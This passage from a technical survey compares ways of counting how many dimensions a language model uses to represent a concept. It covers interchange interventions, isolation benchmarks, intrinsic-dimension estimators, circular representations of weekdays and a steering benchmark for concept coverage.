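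To check whether the subspaces are distinct, the researchers froze each one and tested it on all three datasets. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency subspace scored 0.99 on the dataset that isolates recency, but 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The group binding and stereotype subspaces behaved much more alike, and in Llama-3.1-8B their scores differed by at most 5 points on every dataset. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two subspaces overlap and that the recency subspace is separate. If so, adding the three sizes would count some dimensions twice. But similar scores are only indirect evidence of overlap, which could be tested directly by measuring the angles between the subspaces.

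A high IIA also doesn't show how much a variable matters in ordinary use. Trinley and colleagues combined the three variables in a simple model to predict each language model's choices. The similarity between the predicted and actual choices ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Gemma-2-9B, group binding reached an IIA of 1.00 during the search for the best layer, but leaving it out of the combination reduced the similarity only from 0.958 to 0.957.

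### New inputs

A large subspace may work only on its training pairs, because training has so many numbers to adjust. Choosing a *k*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space means setting *k*(*d* − *k*) independent numbers. With *d* = 4,096, that is about 130,000 numbers for 32 dimensions and 1.8 million for 512.

The clearest evidence of this comes from untrained networks. *Finding Alignments* reports that DAS could partly control the answers of a randomly initialised network once its hidden layer was far larger than its input. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised version of Alpaca's underlying model. IIA reached 69 percent, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66 percent), but fell to zero when they changed the inputs or instructions. In the trained Alpaca, a subspace trained on prices between $5.49 and $8.49 worked just as well for prices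 between $2.51 and $5.51, with an IIA of about 95 percent.

Testing on new inputs therefore guards against a subspace that merely fits its training data, but it doesn't stop *k* from being too large. When *k* equals *d*, the formula gives zero free numbers, because there is only one way to swap the whole activation. That swap usually still transfers the country when tested on new cities, but it also transfers everything else about them. In the days-of-the-week example, swapping all 100 coordinates would succeed in all 42 cases, just as swapping the correct two does.

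### Keeping other facts unchanged

An isolation test checks whether intervening on a subspace leaves other attributes unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of entities with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone. If a subspace carries only the country, replacing Paris's component in that subspace with Tokyo's should change the model's answer about Paris's country but not its completion of "People in Paris speak". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as predicted, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same.

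Huang and colleagues set *k* by hand. They tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama2-7B and kept the value with the highest average of the Cause and Iso scores on development data. Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores, so the average can peak at an intermediate size. With DAS, 512 or 2,048 dimensions did best for most attributes. With a method based on probes, 32 or 128 usually did best when a linear classifier could predict the attribute well. The same benchmark and selection rule can therefore lead to very different sizes depending on how the subspace was trained.

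These sizes are widely spaced, so if 512 scores best, the best value could lie anywhere between 128 and 2,048. The choice also depends on giving the two scores equal weight. For example, if 128 dimensions score 60 for Cause and 90 for Iso, while 512 dimensions score 80 and 75, the larger subspace has the better average, 77.5 against 75. If Iso counts twice as much as Cause, the smaller subspace wins by 80 to 76.7.

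The researchers also trained a version of DAS on both requirements at once. The table compares the two versions' results, in percent, for a city's country.

| Training | Tested on | Country changes (Cause) | Other attributes unchanged (Iso) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country must change | New cities | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| Others must also stay the same | New cities | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Country must change | New prompts | 89.3 | 17.7 |
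| Others must also stay the same | New prompts | 70.7 | 70.5 |

Swapping the country with ordinary DAS usually changes other facts too, although the method does very well when a researcher checks only the country, even on cities that weren't in the training data. Isolation training makes far fewer other facts change but lowers the Cause score by about 18 points. Across the benchmark, DAS with isolation training did well with only about 4 percent of the dimensions, so the larger sizes that often scored best may have been only slightly better.

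*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, combines both requirements in one accuracy score. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the intervention targets, and the other half ask about another attribute, whose answer should stay the same. Leaving the activation unchanged would score about 50 percent. At the best layer, DAS scored 67 percent for country in Gemma-2-2B and 64 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, while swapping the whole activation scored 57 and 53 percent. For continent, DAS scored 85 and 83 percent. The country subspaces therefore improve on a full swap but still fall far short of meeting both requirements.

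MIB's published results compare methods but not values of *k*. For its other task, finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, MIB measures performance at a range of sizes and computes the area under the curve, so no single size has to be chosen. Doing the same for subspaces would make different ranks easier to compare.

A subspace may fail an isolation test because it includes unneeded dimensions or because the attributes depend on each other inside the model. A country determines its continent, so if the model works out the continent from the country, using a perfect country subspace to change Paris's country to Japan would also change its continent to Asia. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method they tried. If that is because the two depend on each other, reducing *k* until the language stays the same could remove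 part of the country's representation. Isolation gives a useful upper limit on *k* only for attributes that the model could plausibly change independently.

### Unused routes to the right answer

A subspace can pass both tests and still not be the one the model normally uses. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism.

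A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a concept *x* is either +1 or −1, and the activation is (*x*, 0, *x*). The model's answer is the sign of the sum of the third coordinate and twice the second. Later layers ignore the first coordinate, and the second is always zero. Only the third normally affects the answer, so the correct subspace is the third axis.

If the base has *x* = 1 and the source has *x* = −1, swapping their positions along the diagonal halfway between the first two axes turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, −1, 1). Twice the second coordinate plus the third goes from 1 to −1, so the answer changes exactly as predicted. The swap has copied the concept from a coordinate that later layers ignore into one that is normally empty.

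This direction has an IIA of 100 percent and would keep it on any number of new inputs. It also passes an isolation test if those coordinates hold nothing else. However, swapping either coordinate alone would change nothing. The swap gives the second coordinate a value of −1, which it never has on ordinary inputs, so comparing swapped activations with ordinary ones might reveal the problem. The rank happens to be right here because both routes have one dimension, but in general an unused route could have more or fewer dimensions than the normal one.

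Zhengxuan Wu and others, including developers of DAS, published a reply in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), one of their arguments is that a subspace found by DAS still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what its explanation is for. The reply is convincing if the aim is to control the model's answer, because the diagonal direction does control it, but it doesn't meet the objection if the aim is to count the dimensions that carry the concept in ordinary use.

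### Many alignments that fit equally well

Even without dormant pathways, more than one answer may be correct. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For each of two algorithms that compute XOR, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithm's intermediate variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

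In repeats of the experiment with many networks and algorithms, fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 3,700 with five. The search covered only groups of whole neurons, and DAS has even more alternatives because it can also use rotated directions. As with the probe subspaces for gender, finding a subspace that works doesn't show that it is the only one.

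These networks are tiny, and the problem may be less severe in language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the networks had fewer perfect alignments, though the decline levelled off after four functions. A language model performs far more tasks, so it might have fewer alternative alignments, but nobody can list all its alignments to check.

Researchers can at least compare the subspaces from separate training runs. *Finding Alignments* and Wu and colleagues both trained from three random starting points and reported the most accurate run. Reporting only the best run makes sense when some runs get stuck at poor solutions, but it doesn't show whether the good runs reached the same subspace. If two equally accurate runs of Boundless DAS learned 50 and 300 dimensions, the learned size would reflect the starting point as much as the concept.

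## Intrinsic dimension and coverage for days, years and animals

The criteria applied so far to gender, truth, refusal and facts all count the dimensions of a linear subspace. But the representations of some concepts seem to lie along a curve. A curve can bend through many linear dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is one because a single coordinate locates any point on it. Intrinsic-dimension estimators try to recover this lower count from the distances between neighbouring activations.

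### Two nearest neighbours

For each point, the TwoNN estimator divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, $r_2$, by the distance to the nearest, $r_1$, to get the ratio μ = $r_2/r_1$. In a space with many dimensions, this ratio is usually close to 1, because a slightly larger radius encloses far more volume. On a line, the second neighbour is often several times as far away as the first.

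Facco and colleagues derived the exact relationship for points spread with constant density in *d* dimensions. The chance that the ratio exceeds *x* is $x^{-d}$. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, a quarter of those in a plane, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. It follows that the natural logarithm of the ratio averages 1/*d*, which gives a simple estimate from *n* points:

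$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\log \mu_1 + \dots + \log \mu_n}$$

For example, suppose four points have ratios of 1.20, 1.50, 1.80 and 2.28. The logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.82, which add up to 2.0. The estimated dimension is the number of points divided by this sum, which is 4/2, or 2.

Four points are far too few in practice. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) replaces *n* with *n* − 1 to remove a small bias, and shows that the standard error is roughly the dimension divided by √*n*. With 1,000 points and a true dimension of 2, the standard error is only about 0.06, so large errors usually come from data that violate the method's assumptions.

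A heavy tail of outliers is one such violation. Facco and colleagues fit a line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using the mean, and discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with extreme outliers, discarding those points raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. For a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 with or without this step.

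### More neighbours and larger scales

An older estimator, by Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel, uses the *k* nearest neighbours of each point (*k* is not a rank here). It divides the *k*th neighbour's distance by each nearer neighbour's distance and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The reciprocal of that average estimates the dimension around the point. With two neighbours, each point has only one ratio, the same one that TwoNN uses.

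The researcher then has to combine the estimates for all the points. In the four-point example, the estimates are 5.5, 2.5, 1.7 and 1.2, and their average is 2.7 instead of 2. A few points with ratios close to 1 produce very large estimates, which pull the average up. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) describes correcting this by averaging the reciprocals of the estimates and inverting the result, which gives 2 again in this example.

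Multi-scale variants of TwoNN compare the distances to more distant neighbours. Denti and colleagues' version, Gride, can use, for example, the 20th and 40th neighbours, and repeating it at several scales shows whether the estimate is stable. In one of their examples, 5,000 points lie along a spiral in three dimensions, with a little noise added. The spiral is one-dimensional, but the noise raised the TwoNN estimate to 2.99. Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but require the density of points to be roughly constant over a larger region.

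### Few samples, noise and clusters

Small samples tend to make the estimates too low, and the error grows with the dimension. *A New Estimator of Intrinsic Dimension Based on the Multipoint Morisita Index* (2014) tested the Levina–Bickel estimator on 1,000 points drawn uniformly from spaces of known dimension. The estimates were 1.95 for two dimensions and 5.92 for seven. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) lists this underestimation and sensitivity to uneven sampling as the estimator's two main drawbacks.

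Collecting more data reduces underestimation, but it also brings nearest neighbours closer together, so noise affects the estimate more. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that larger samples did not improve estimates from noisy data. TwoNN's estimates went from too low to too high as the sample grew, so at some size in between, the estimate would be right only because the two errors cancelled.

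Clusters are probably the most serious problem for studying concepts. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts for each day of the week. The nearest neighbours of a Monday activation are probably other Monday activations, so the estimate measures how prompts for the same day differ rather than how the days are arranged.

Near-duplicate texts cause the opposite error. If every text has one near-copy at a distance of 0.01 and its next neighbour at a distance of 1, the log ratio is 4.6 and the estimated dimension is 0.2, whatever the rest of the data look like.

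### How a curve fills several flat dimensions

The constructed circle of days had an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a short arc is almost straight, and a rank of 2, because the whole circle spans a plane.

A curve with more bends can need many more. Consider the points

$$(\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta,\; \cos 2\theta,\; \sin 2\theta)$$

One angle still determines each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If the angles are evenly spread, the four coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The participation ratio is then exactly 4, and a 90 percent rule keeps all four dimensions. Adding cos 3θ and sin 3θ would raise both counts to six. A concept's intrinsic dimension therefore sets a minimum for the number of flat dimensions but no maximum.

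### Testing whether a circle splits into simpler features

A plane that contains a concept might hold two unrelated one-dimensional concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names, or into a mixture of parts that never occur together, as when each dog breed has its own direction.

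The researchers turned this definition into two scores for a cloud of points in a plane. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, where zero means the coordinates are independent at some rotation. A circle scores high because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, however the axes are turned. The second score is the largest share of points in a narrow band around any line. This share is high for a mixture but low for seven days on a circle, because a line can pass through at most two of them.

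They applied the scores to GPT-2 using sparse autoencoders. They grouped similar learned directions into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone, and scored planes made from neighbouring principal components. The clusters for days, years of the twentieth century and months, all of which form circles, ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. When the two scores were combined differently, months fell to 105th, while the other two stayed near the top. The scores are a good way to shortlist candidates, but a cluster's exact rank means little.

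These tests can show that a plane doesn't split into two lines, but not that the concept has only two dimensions, because the researchers scored only planes. The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component is an intensity direction that sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. A cone spans three flat dimensions, but two numbers (the angle and the intensity) locate a point on it. Whether the day of the week has two dimensions or three depends on whether intensity counts as part of the concept.

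### Changing the day on the circle

The paper tested whether models use the circles by setting problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a clear geometric shape doesn't guarantee that a model can compute with it.

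The researchers then moved activations around the circle in the two larger models. They reduced the activations to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them to a position on a circle. They set that position to a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

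Intervening on the circle usually worked better than swapping all five principal components, even though the circle's plane lies within those five. Swapping the five components leaves any other traces of the original day in the activation, where later layers can use them, while the circle experiment averages those traces away. The result shows that two dimensions are enough when nothing else in the activation contradicts them, but not that the rest of the activation has no information about the day.

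A plane found without the arithmetic problems did nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane from a sparse-autoencoder cluster shifted the model's preference towards the new day by an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe trained on the problems (lower is better). At layer 6, without retraining, the cluster's plane scored −2.32, but the probe had almost no effect (0.03). The probe seems to have fitted details specific to layer 8, which is a reason to test a concept subspace in neighbouring layers.

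### Seven points or a continuous ring

The days lie at separate points on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension depends on whether points on the arcs between them also have meaning. The same paper gives some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, as if the angle measured time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt this interpretation. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. When the researchers moved activations up to halfway to the next day in prompts that asked for an hour, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance outside the plane, along the direction that separates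 late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Two more experiments favour separate points. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The representations of sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved towards the centre along the spoke of one day rather than falling between the two days.

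This is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't use the arcs for time of day or uncertainty, though they could represent something nobody has tested for. If the days are seven separate points, their intrinsic dimension is 0. If the distance from the centre also counts, because it represents certainty, each day becomes a line and the intrinsic dimension is 1. The flat count is 2 in every case, so a researcher who needs a subspace for an intervention doesn't have to settle the intrinsic dimension first.

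### Character counts on a curve in six dimensions

The representation of a quantity with more possible values can bend through more dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains.

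They averaged the model's activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran a principal component analysis on the 150 averages. Six components held 95 percent of the variance. In the first three components, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix. Averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to the count, so a 95 percent rule is much less likely to include noise here than with individual activations.

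The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 by construction, not from a nearest-neighbour estimate. The activations are sorted by a single number, and any smooth path through the 150 ordered averages is a curve. The number of bends is the finding, since the averages could have fallen along a straight line or spread over as many as 149 dimensions.

A tolerance rule based on probe error would probably give the character count one dimension rather than six. A linear regression, which uses only one direction, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). If every count from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical error would be about five characters. Probes that treated each count as a separate class had a similar root mean squared error of 5.

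Gurnee and colleagues say the model would still use more dimensions, partly to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, the activations for neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the activation for 150 would have to be much longer than the activation for 1. But the model normalises activations, which removes most differences in length. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, the activations for all the counts can have similar lengths and still be far apart.

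The other reason is computational: attention heads detect the end of a line by comparing the character count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. A head can rotate one curve so that the match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the comparison would just multiply two numbers, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking at the right place.

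The number of characters remaining in the line covers a smaller range, and two components captured 92 percent of the variance in its representation. This fits the resolution explanation, since a representation needs fewer dimensions when it has fewer values to distinguish.

Interventions confirm that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Ablating the leading components of the averages made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional part of one count's average with that of another count changed whether the model broke the line. Six dimensions are therefore enough to control this behaviour, though fewer might also work.

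Other methods give different numbers for the same quantity. Six components held only 82 percent of the variance in the weights of the 150 class probes, so a 95 percent rule would require more than six. A method related to sparse autoencoders described the curve with ten features, each active over its own range of counts. Ten features can fit in six dimensions because their directions don't have to be perpendicular.

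### Estimates for whole datasets

Most published estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models don't isolate a concept. For *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) fed thousands of sentences to Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and took the activation at the last token of each sentence. The TwoNN estimate stayed at around ten regardless of the model's hidden size. The number of principal components needed to explain 99 percent of the variance was on the order of a thousand and grew in proportion to hidden size, with a correlation above 0.99.

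The growth in the number of components is a poor measure of how complex the representations are, because noise can produce it. In the constructed example, a 99 percent rule kept 95 of the 100 dimensions of the matched differences. If the activations had 200 coordinates with the same noise in each, the rule would keep 194, even though the days would still lie in a plane.

The flat TwoNN estimate is more informative, because noise that filled every added dimension would have raised it. But the value of ten may be too low. An estimate near ten seems plausible for Lee and colleagues' artificial sentences, which had at most 12 independently chosen words, but ordinary text varies in many more ways and also gave an estimate of around ten. This may be partly because the estimator tends to underestimate high dimensions. Comparisons between datasets are probably more reliable than the estimates themselves.

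*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied TwoNN, Gride and the Levina–Bickel estimator to 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimates typically rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports intrinsic dimensions of 1 to 3 percent of the number of activation dimensions in six models, which would be about 8 to 23 for a model with 768 dimensions. It also cites evidence that the token embeddings, before the first layer, don't lie on a smooth surface of any dimension, although an estimator would still return a number for them.

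| Study | What each point is | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One sentence | The whole dataset |
| Joshi and colleagues | One question | The whole dataset |
| Mabrok | One token in its context | The whole dataset |
| *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* | An activation rebuilt from one cluster | A single concept, such as days |
| Gurnee and colleagues | The average for one character count | A single concept |

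A dataset's intrinsic dimension doesn't determine how many dimensions each concept in it has. A value of ten might come from ten one-dimensional concepts or from one ten-dimensional concept.

To study one concept, a researcher has to remove variation from other sources. Gupta and colleagues did this for the days of the week by taking excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replacing that last word with each of the other six. At first, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, almost as much as the distance between neighbouring days. Subtracting the average over the seven versions of each excerpt reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the original scatter came from the context, which shifts all seven days together.

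### Measuring how much of a concept a subspace covers

Nearest-neighbour distances can't show whether a subspace contains all the animals or only the mammals. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests this by drawing random points from a proposed representation and checking what a model writes when given them. The benchmark covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

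For each value of a concept, such as *lion*, they collected sentences that end with that word and recorded the activation just before it. They then used ten methods to build representations. Most of these were affine subspaces, which are flat like ordinary subspaces but need not pass through the origin. A point in one has the form

$$s = Lq + b$$

where the *k* columns of *L* are the directions of the subspace, *q* is a list of *k* random coefficients, and *b* is the offset, here the average activation for the concept. They tried ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but stopped at 4 for days.

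While the model answers an unrelated request, the intervention replaces its activation *h* with (1 − α)*h* + α*s*, and α shrinks as the answer goes on so that the text stays fluent. Each test used five requests and 30 sampled points per request. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, being fluent and following the request.

The coverage score, called "diversity" in the benchmark, measures how evenly the answers are spread over the concept. It is the sum of two entropies, one for individual values such as *lion* and *sparrow* and one for categories such as mammals and birds, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. With four categories, the category entropy is 0 if every animal is a mammal, 0.68 if 70 percent are mammals and 10 percent belong to each of the other categories, and 1 if all four are equally common. Days and years have no categories,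 so each value counts as its own category.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, three scores of 2 and one of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1.14 but an ordinary average of 1.63.

### Subspaces, single directions and the offset

Affine subspaces clearly beat single directions. The table shows average scores over the six concepts for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B.

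| Method | Concept mentioned | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction, trained | 0.34 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| Single direction, difference in means | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Affine subspace, differences between class means | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These results do not show that animals and countries need more than one dimension, because the methods differ in offset as well as in rank. The single directions pass through the origin, while the affine subspaces pass through the concept's average. Coverage is only slightly lower for the better single direction than for the affine subspace. The methods differ more in how often the answers mention the concept at all.

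Appapogu and colleagues separated the two factors by setting the offset to zero while keeping the same directions. Scores fell in all four models. To see why, suppose the average animal activation is (10, 0, 0), and individual animals differ from it by about 1 in the last two coordinates. The plane through the origin along those two coordinates captures all the differences between animals, but every point in it is at least 10 units from any animal's activation. Adding the offset moves the plane so that it contains the animals' activations.

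The offset matters so much partly because the intervention here replaces part of the activation with a sampled point, which must itself be a plausible activation. An interchange intervention adds only the difference between two activations within the subspace, so any offset they share cancels. The offset's importance in this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that interchange experiments have been using the wrong subspaces.

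An offset can also lower the dimension count. A line that misses the origin is an affine subspace of dimension 1, but the smallest linear subspace that contains it is a plane. A rank of 1 in this benchmark can therefore correspond to a rank of 2 in an uncentred analysis, much as centring the contrast differences can change a count by one.

The directions matter too. Random points around the average scored only 0.2 below the best subspace in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, but did substantially worse in the other three. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that finding the centre may be at least as important as finding the directions in Gemma-3-1B, but that the centre alone may not be enough in the other models.

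### A curve for the days of the week

For days of the week, the benchmark also tested a curve fitted through the average activations for the seven days. The table gives overall scores for the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction, difference in means | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
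| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Asking for a day in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve through all seven days scores highest in two of the three models, but it uses more information than the subspaces, whose estimates leave out some days. The curve with missing days is the fairer comparison. It matches the best subspace in one model and scores slightly lower in the other two. A curve is therefore competitive with a flat subspace for representing days, but these scores don't show that it is better. Fitting a curve also requires values with a known order, so the method can't yet be applied to animals.

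### When the score is flat over k

In Gemma-3-1B, the affine subspaces scored about the same at every rank from 1 to 16, with slight gains for some concepts. Animals would have one dimension by the usual saturation rule.

The constructed circle shows why this conclusion would be wrong. If a model's output day depended only on the sampled point, points sampled along a line through the circle's centre would produce only two of the seven days, one on each side of the centre, and the entropy would be 0.36 of its maximum. Points sampled from a plane would produce every day equally often, and the entropy would reach its maximum, so coverage would rise steeply from rank 1 to rank 2.

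The flat curve in the real model suggests that much of the variety comes from outside the subspace. The intervention keeps part of the original activation, so the same sampled point can produce different animals for different requests. A point near the concept's average may also just prompt the model to mention some animal, with the context determining which one. If so, the benchmark overstates how much of the variety comes from the subspace.

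The overall score is also not very sensitive to coverage. If the other three scores are 1.6, 1.9 and 1.4, raising coverage by a third, from 1.2 to 1.6, raises the overall score only from 1.48 to 1.61. That increase of 0.13 is about the same as the standard deviation between data splits for the best methods. A researcher choosing *k* should therefore plot coverage as well as the overall score.

Because the curve is flat, someone who wants a model to mention a variety of animals, as in the benchmark, can use one direction with the right offset and has little reason to estimate 16. Making the model mention a particular animal is a harder test, because different animals then need distinct positions in the subspace. A researcher could move the activation to the position for *sparrow*, for example, and count how often the model writes that word as *k* increases. That count could keep rising long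 after coverage has levelled off.

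## Why the criteria disagree and which one fits which purpose

The reported counts range from 0 to 2,048 dimensions across the six groups of concepts. The models and datasets differ, but much of the spread arises because they are counts of different things.

| Concept | Criterion | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in word pairs | Scree plot against random vectors | 1 | Directions that stand out from chance |
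| Recalled facts | 98% of the cross-covariance | About 60 to 74 | Directions that link activations to answers |
| Parts of speech in BERT | Probe accuracy, 5-point tolerance | 4 to 10 | Directions a probe needs to tell 45 tags apart |
| Speaker identity | Retention, 5-point tolerance | 300 | Directions a probe needs to recognise new speakers |
| Speaker identity | Leakage, 5-point tolerance | 500 | Directions to remove before a new probe fails |
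| Truth of statements | Mostly probes and class means | 1 to 8 | Directions related to truth in one particular mix of statements |
| Safety refusal | Saturation of steering and ablation | 1 | Directions needed to control refusal |
| Safety refusal | Concept cones | Up to 5 | Perpendicular directions that each control refusal |
| Price above a limit | Boundless DAS | About 205 to 410 | Directions left in a swap that still works |
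| Attributes of entities | DAS, Cause and Iso scores | Mostly 512 or 2,048 | The tested size with the best balance of the two scores |
| Days of the week | Linear span | 2 | Flat dimensions that contain the circle |
| Days of the week | Intrinsic dimension | 0 or 1 | Coordinates needed to locate a day |
| Animals, smallest model | Steering score over *k* | 1 | Dimensions after which the score stops rising |

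### Five counts for one concept

Cho and colleagues come closest to comparing the criteria directly. They applied several of them to a single concept, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is correct.

| Criterion | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension at the best layer | 8 to 12 |
| Peak of held-out probe accuracy | 2 to 8 |
| Peak of interchange interventions | 1 to 5 |
| Erasure with RLACE | 1 |
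| Erasure by repeated probing | More than 32 |

The two erasure results come from the same five models. RLACE searches for the direction whose removal most lowers a probe's performance, and removing that one direction brought AUROC down to chance. Repeated probing, which Ying and colleagues used to look for further truth directions, still left AUROC between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds. So how a researcher picks the directions can matter as much as the criterion.

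The interchange result is weak evidence for more than one dimension. Going from one dimension to the best size raised the score by at most 0.011, so a tolerance of 0.02 would give one dimension in all five models. The experiment also used stored activations and aimed to flip a classifier's prediction, so it doesn't show how many dimensions a model uses to produce its answers.

### Different objects of measurement

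Singular values describe a matrix but don't measure how well it works on a task, so they can suggest a different number of dimensions than task accuracy does. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found a large gap between the two counts in Llama-2-7B. They chose 80 attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, that copy the meaning of earlier words. Each head's weights define a transformation with a rank of at most 128, but the sum of all 80 has the full rank of 4,096, judging by its singular values.

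Feucht and colleagues applied this sum to the activations for single words and did arithmetic with the results. For example, Athens minus Greece plus China should land closest to Beijing. Applying the sum raised accuracy from 47 to 80 percent, and accuracy remained high even when they set all but its 256 largest singular values to zero.

Counting non-zero singular values would give 4,096 dimensions here, while task accuracy gives at most 256. Even 256 may be weak evidence of how many dimensions word meaning takes. Projecting points onto 256 random directions typically changes the distances between them by only about 4 percent, apart from an overall rescaling. Accuracy on a nearest-neighbour test might therefore hold up even if the 256 dimensions were chosen at random.

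### Nuisance variation

Variation unrelated to the concept raises explained-variance counts when it is spread over many directions, and lowers them towards 1 when it lies mostly in one direction, as with massive activations. It can also raise the intrinsic dimension, as text length did for the circle of days. It has little effect on counts from jointly trained probes.

Nuisance variation can also change which directions a subspace contains without changing their number. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 reasoning concepts in six forms, including English prose, Python and mathematical notation. They built one ten-dimensional subspace from the leading components of all the activations and another from the 18 concept averages. For each subspace, they replaced the part of an activation that lay in it with the corresponding part from the same concept in another form, then checked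 how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

The share was 60 to 74 percent with the high-variance subspace and 90 to 96 percent with the subspace from the averages. The high-variance directions mostly encode the form of the text, so swapping them put features of English prose into a Python prompt. Both subspaces have ten dimensions, but only the one from the averages is a reasonable candidate for representing the concepts.

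### Redundant copies

If a model stores the same information in several places, one copy is enough for a probe. Redundancy therefore leaves retention counts low, and often additive steering counts too, but it raises counts based on removal because every copy must be erased, as with gender in the biographies.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a similar pattern. The study trained probes for different kinds of harm and stacked their weight vectors in a matrix, which had a rank of 1 at a 95 percent threshold in all but one layer. A second set of probes, trained after the first set's directions were removed, also pointed mostly one way, with a rank of 1 at an 84 percent threshold. The first set alone would suggest that harmfulness has one dimension, but a second, perpendicular direction seems to contain related information.

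Repeated probing can also give a low count simply because the signal is weak. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes for whether a scene is physically possible fell to near chance within two or three rounds, and concludes that the concept has roughly two or three main directions. But the first probe was only 70.1 percent accurate, so there wasn't much accuracy to lose.

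### Curvature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the shapes of several concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns of the table follow from the ideal version of each shape.

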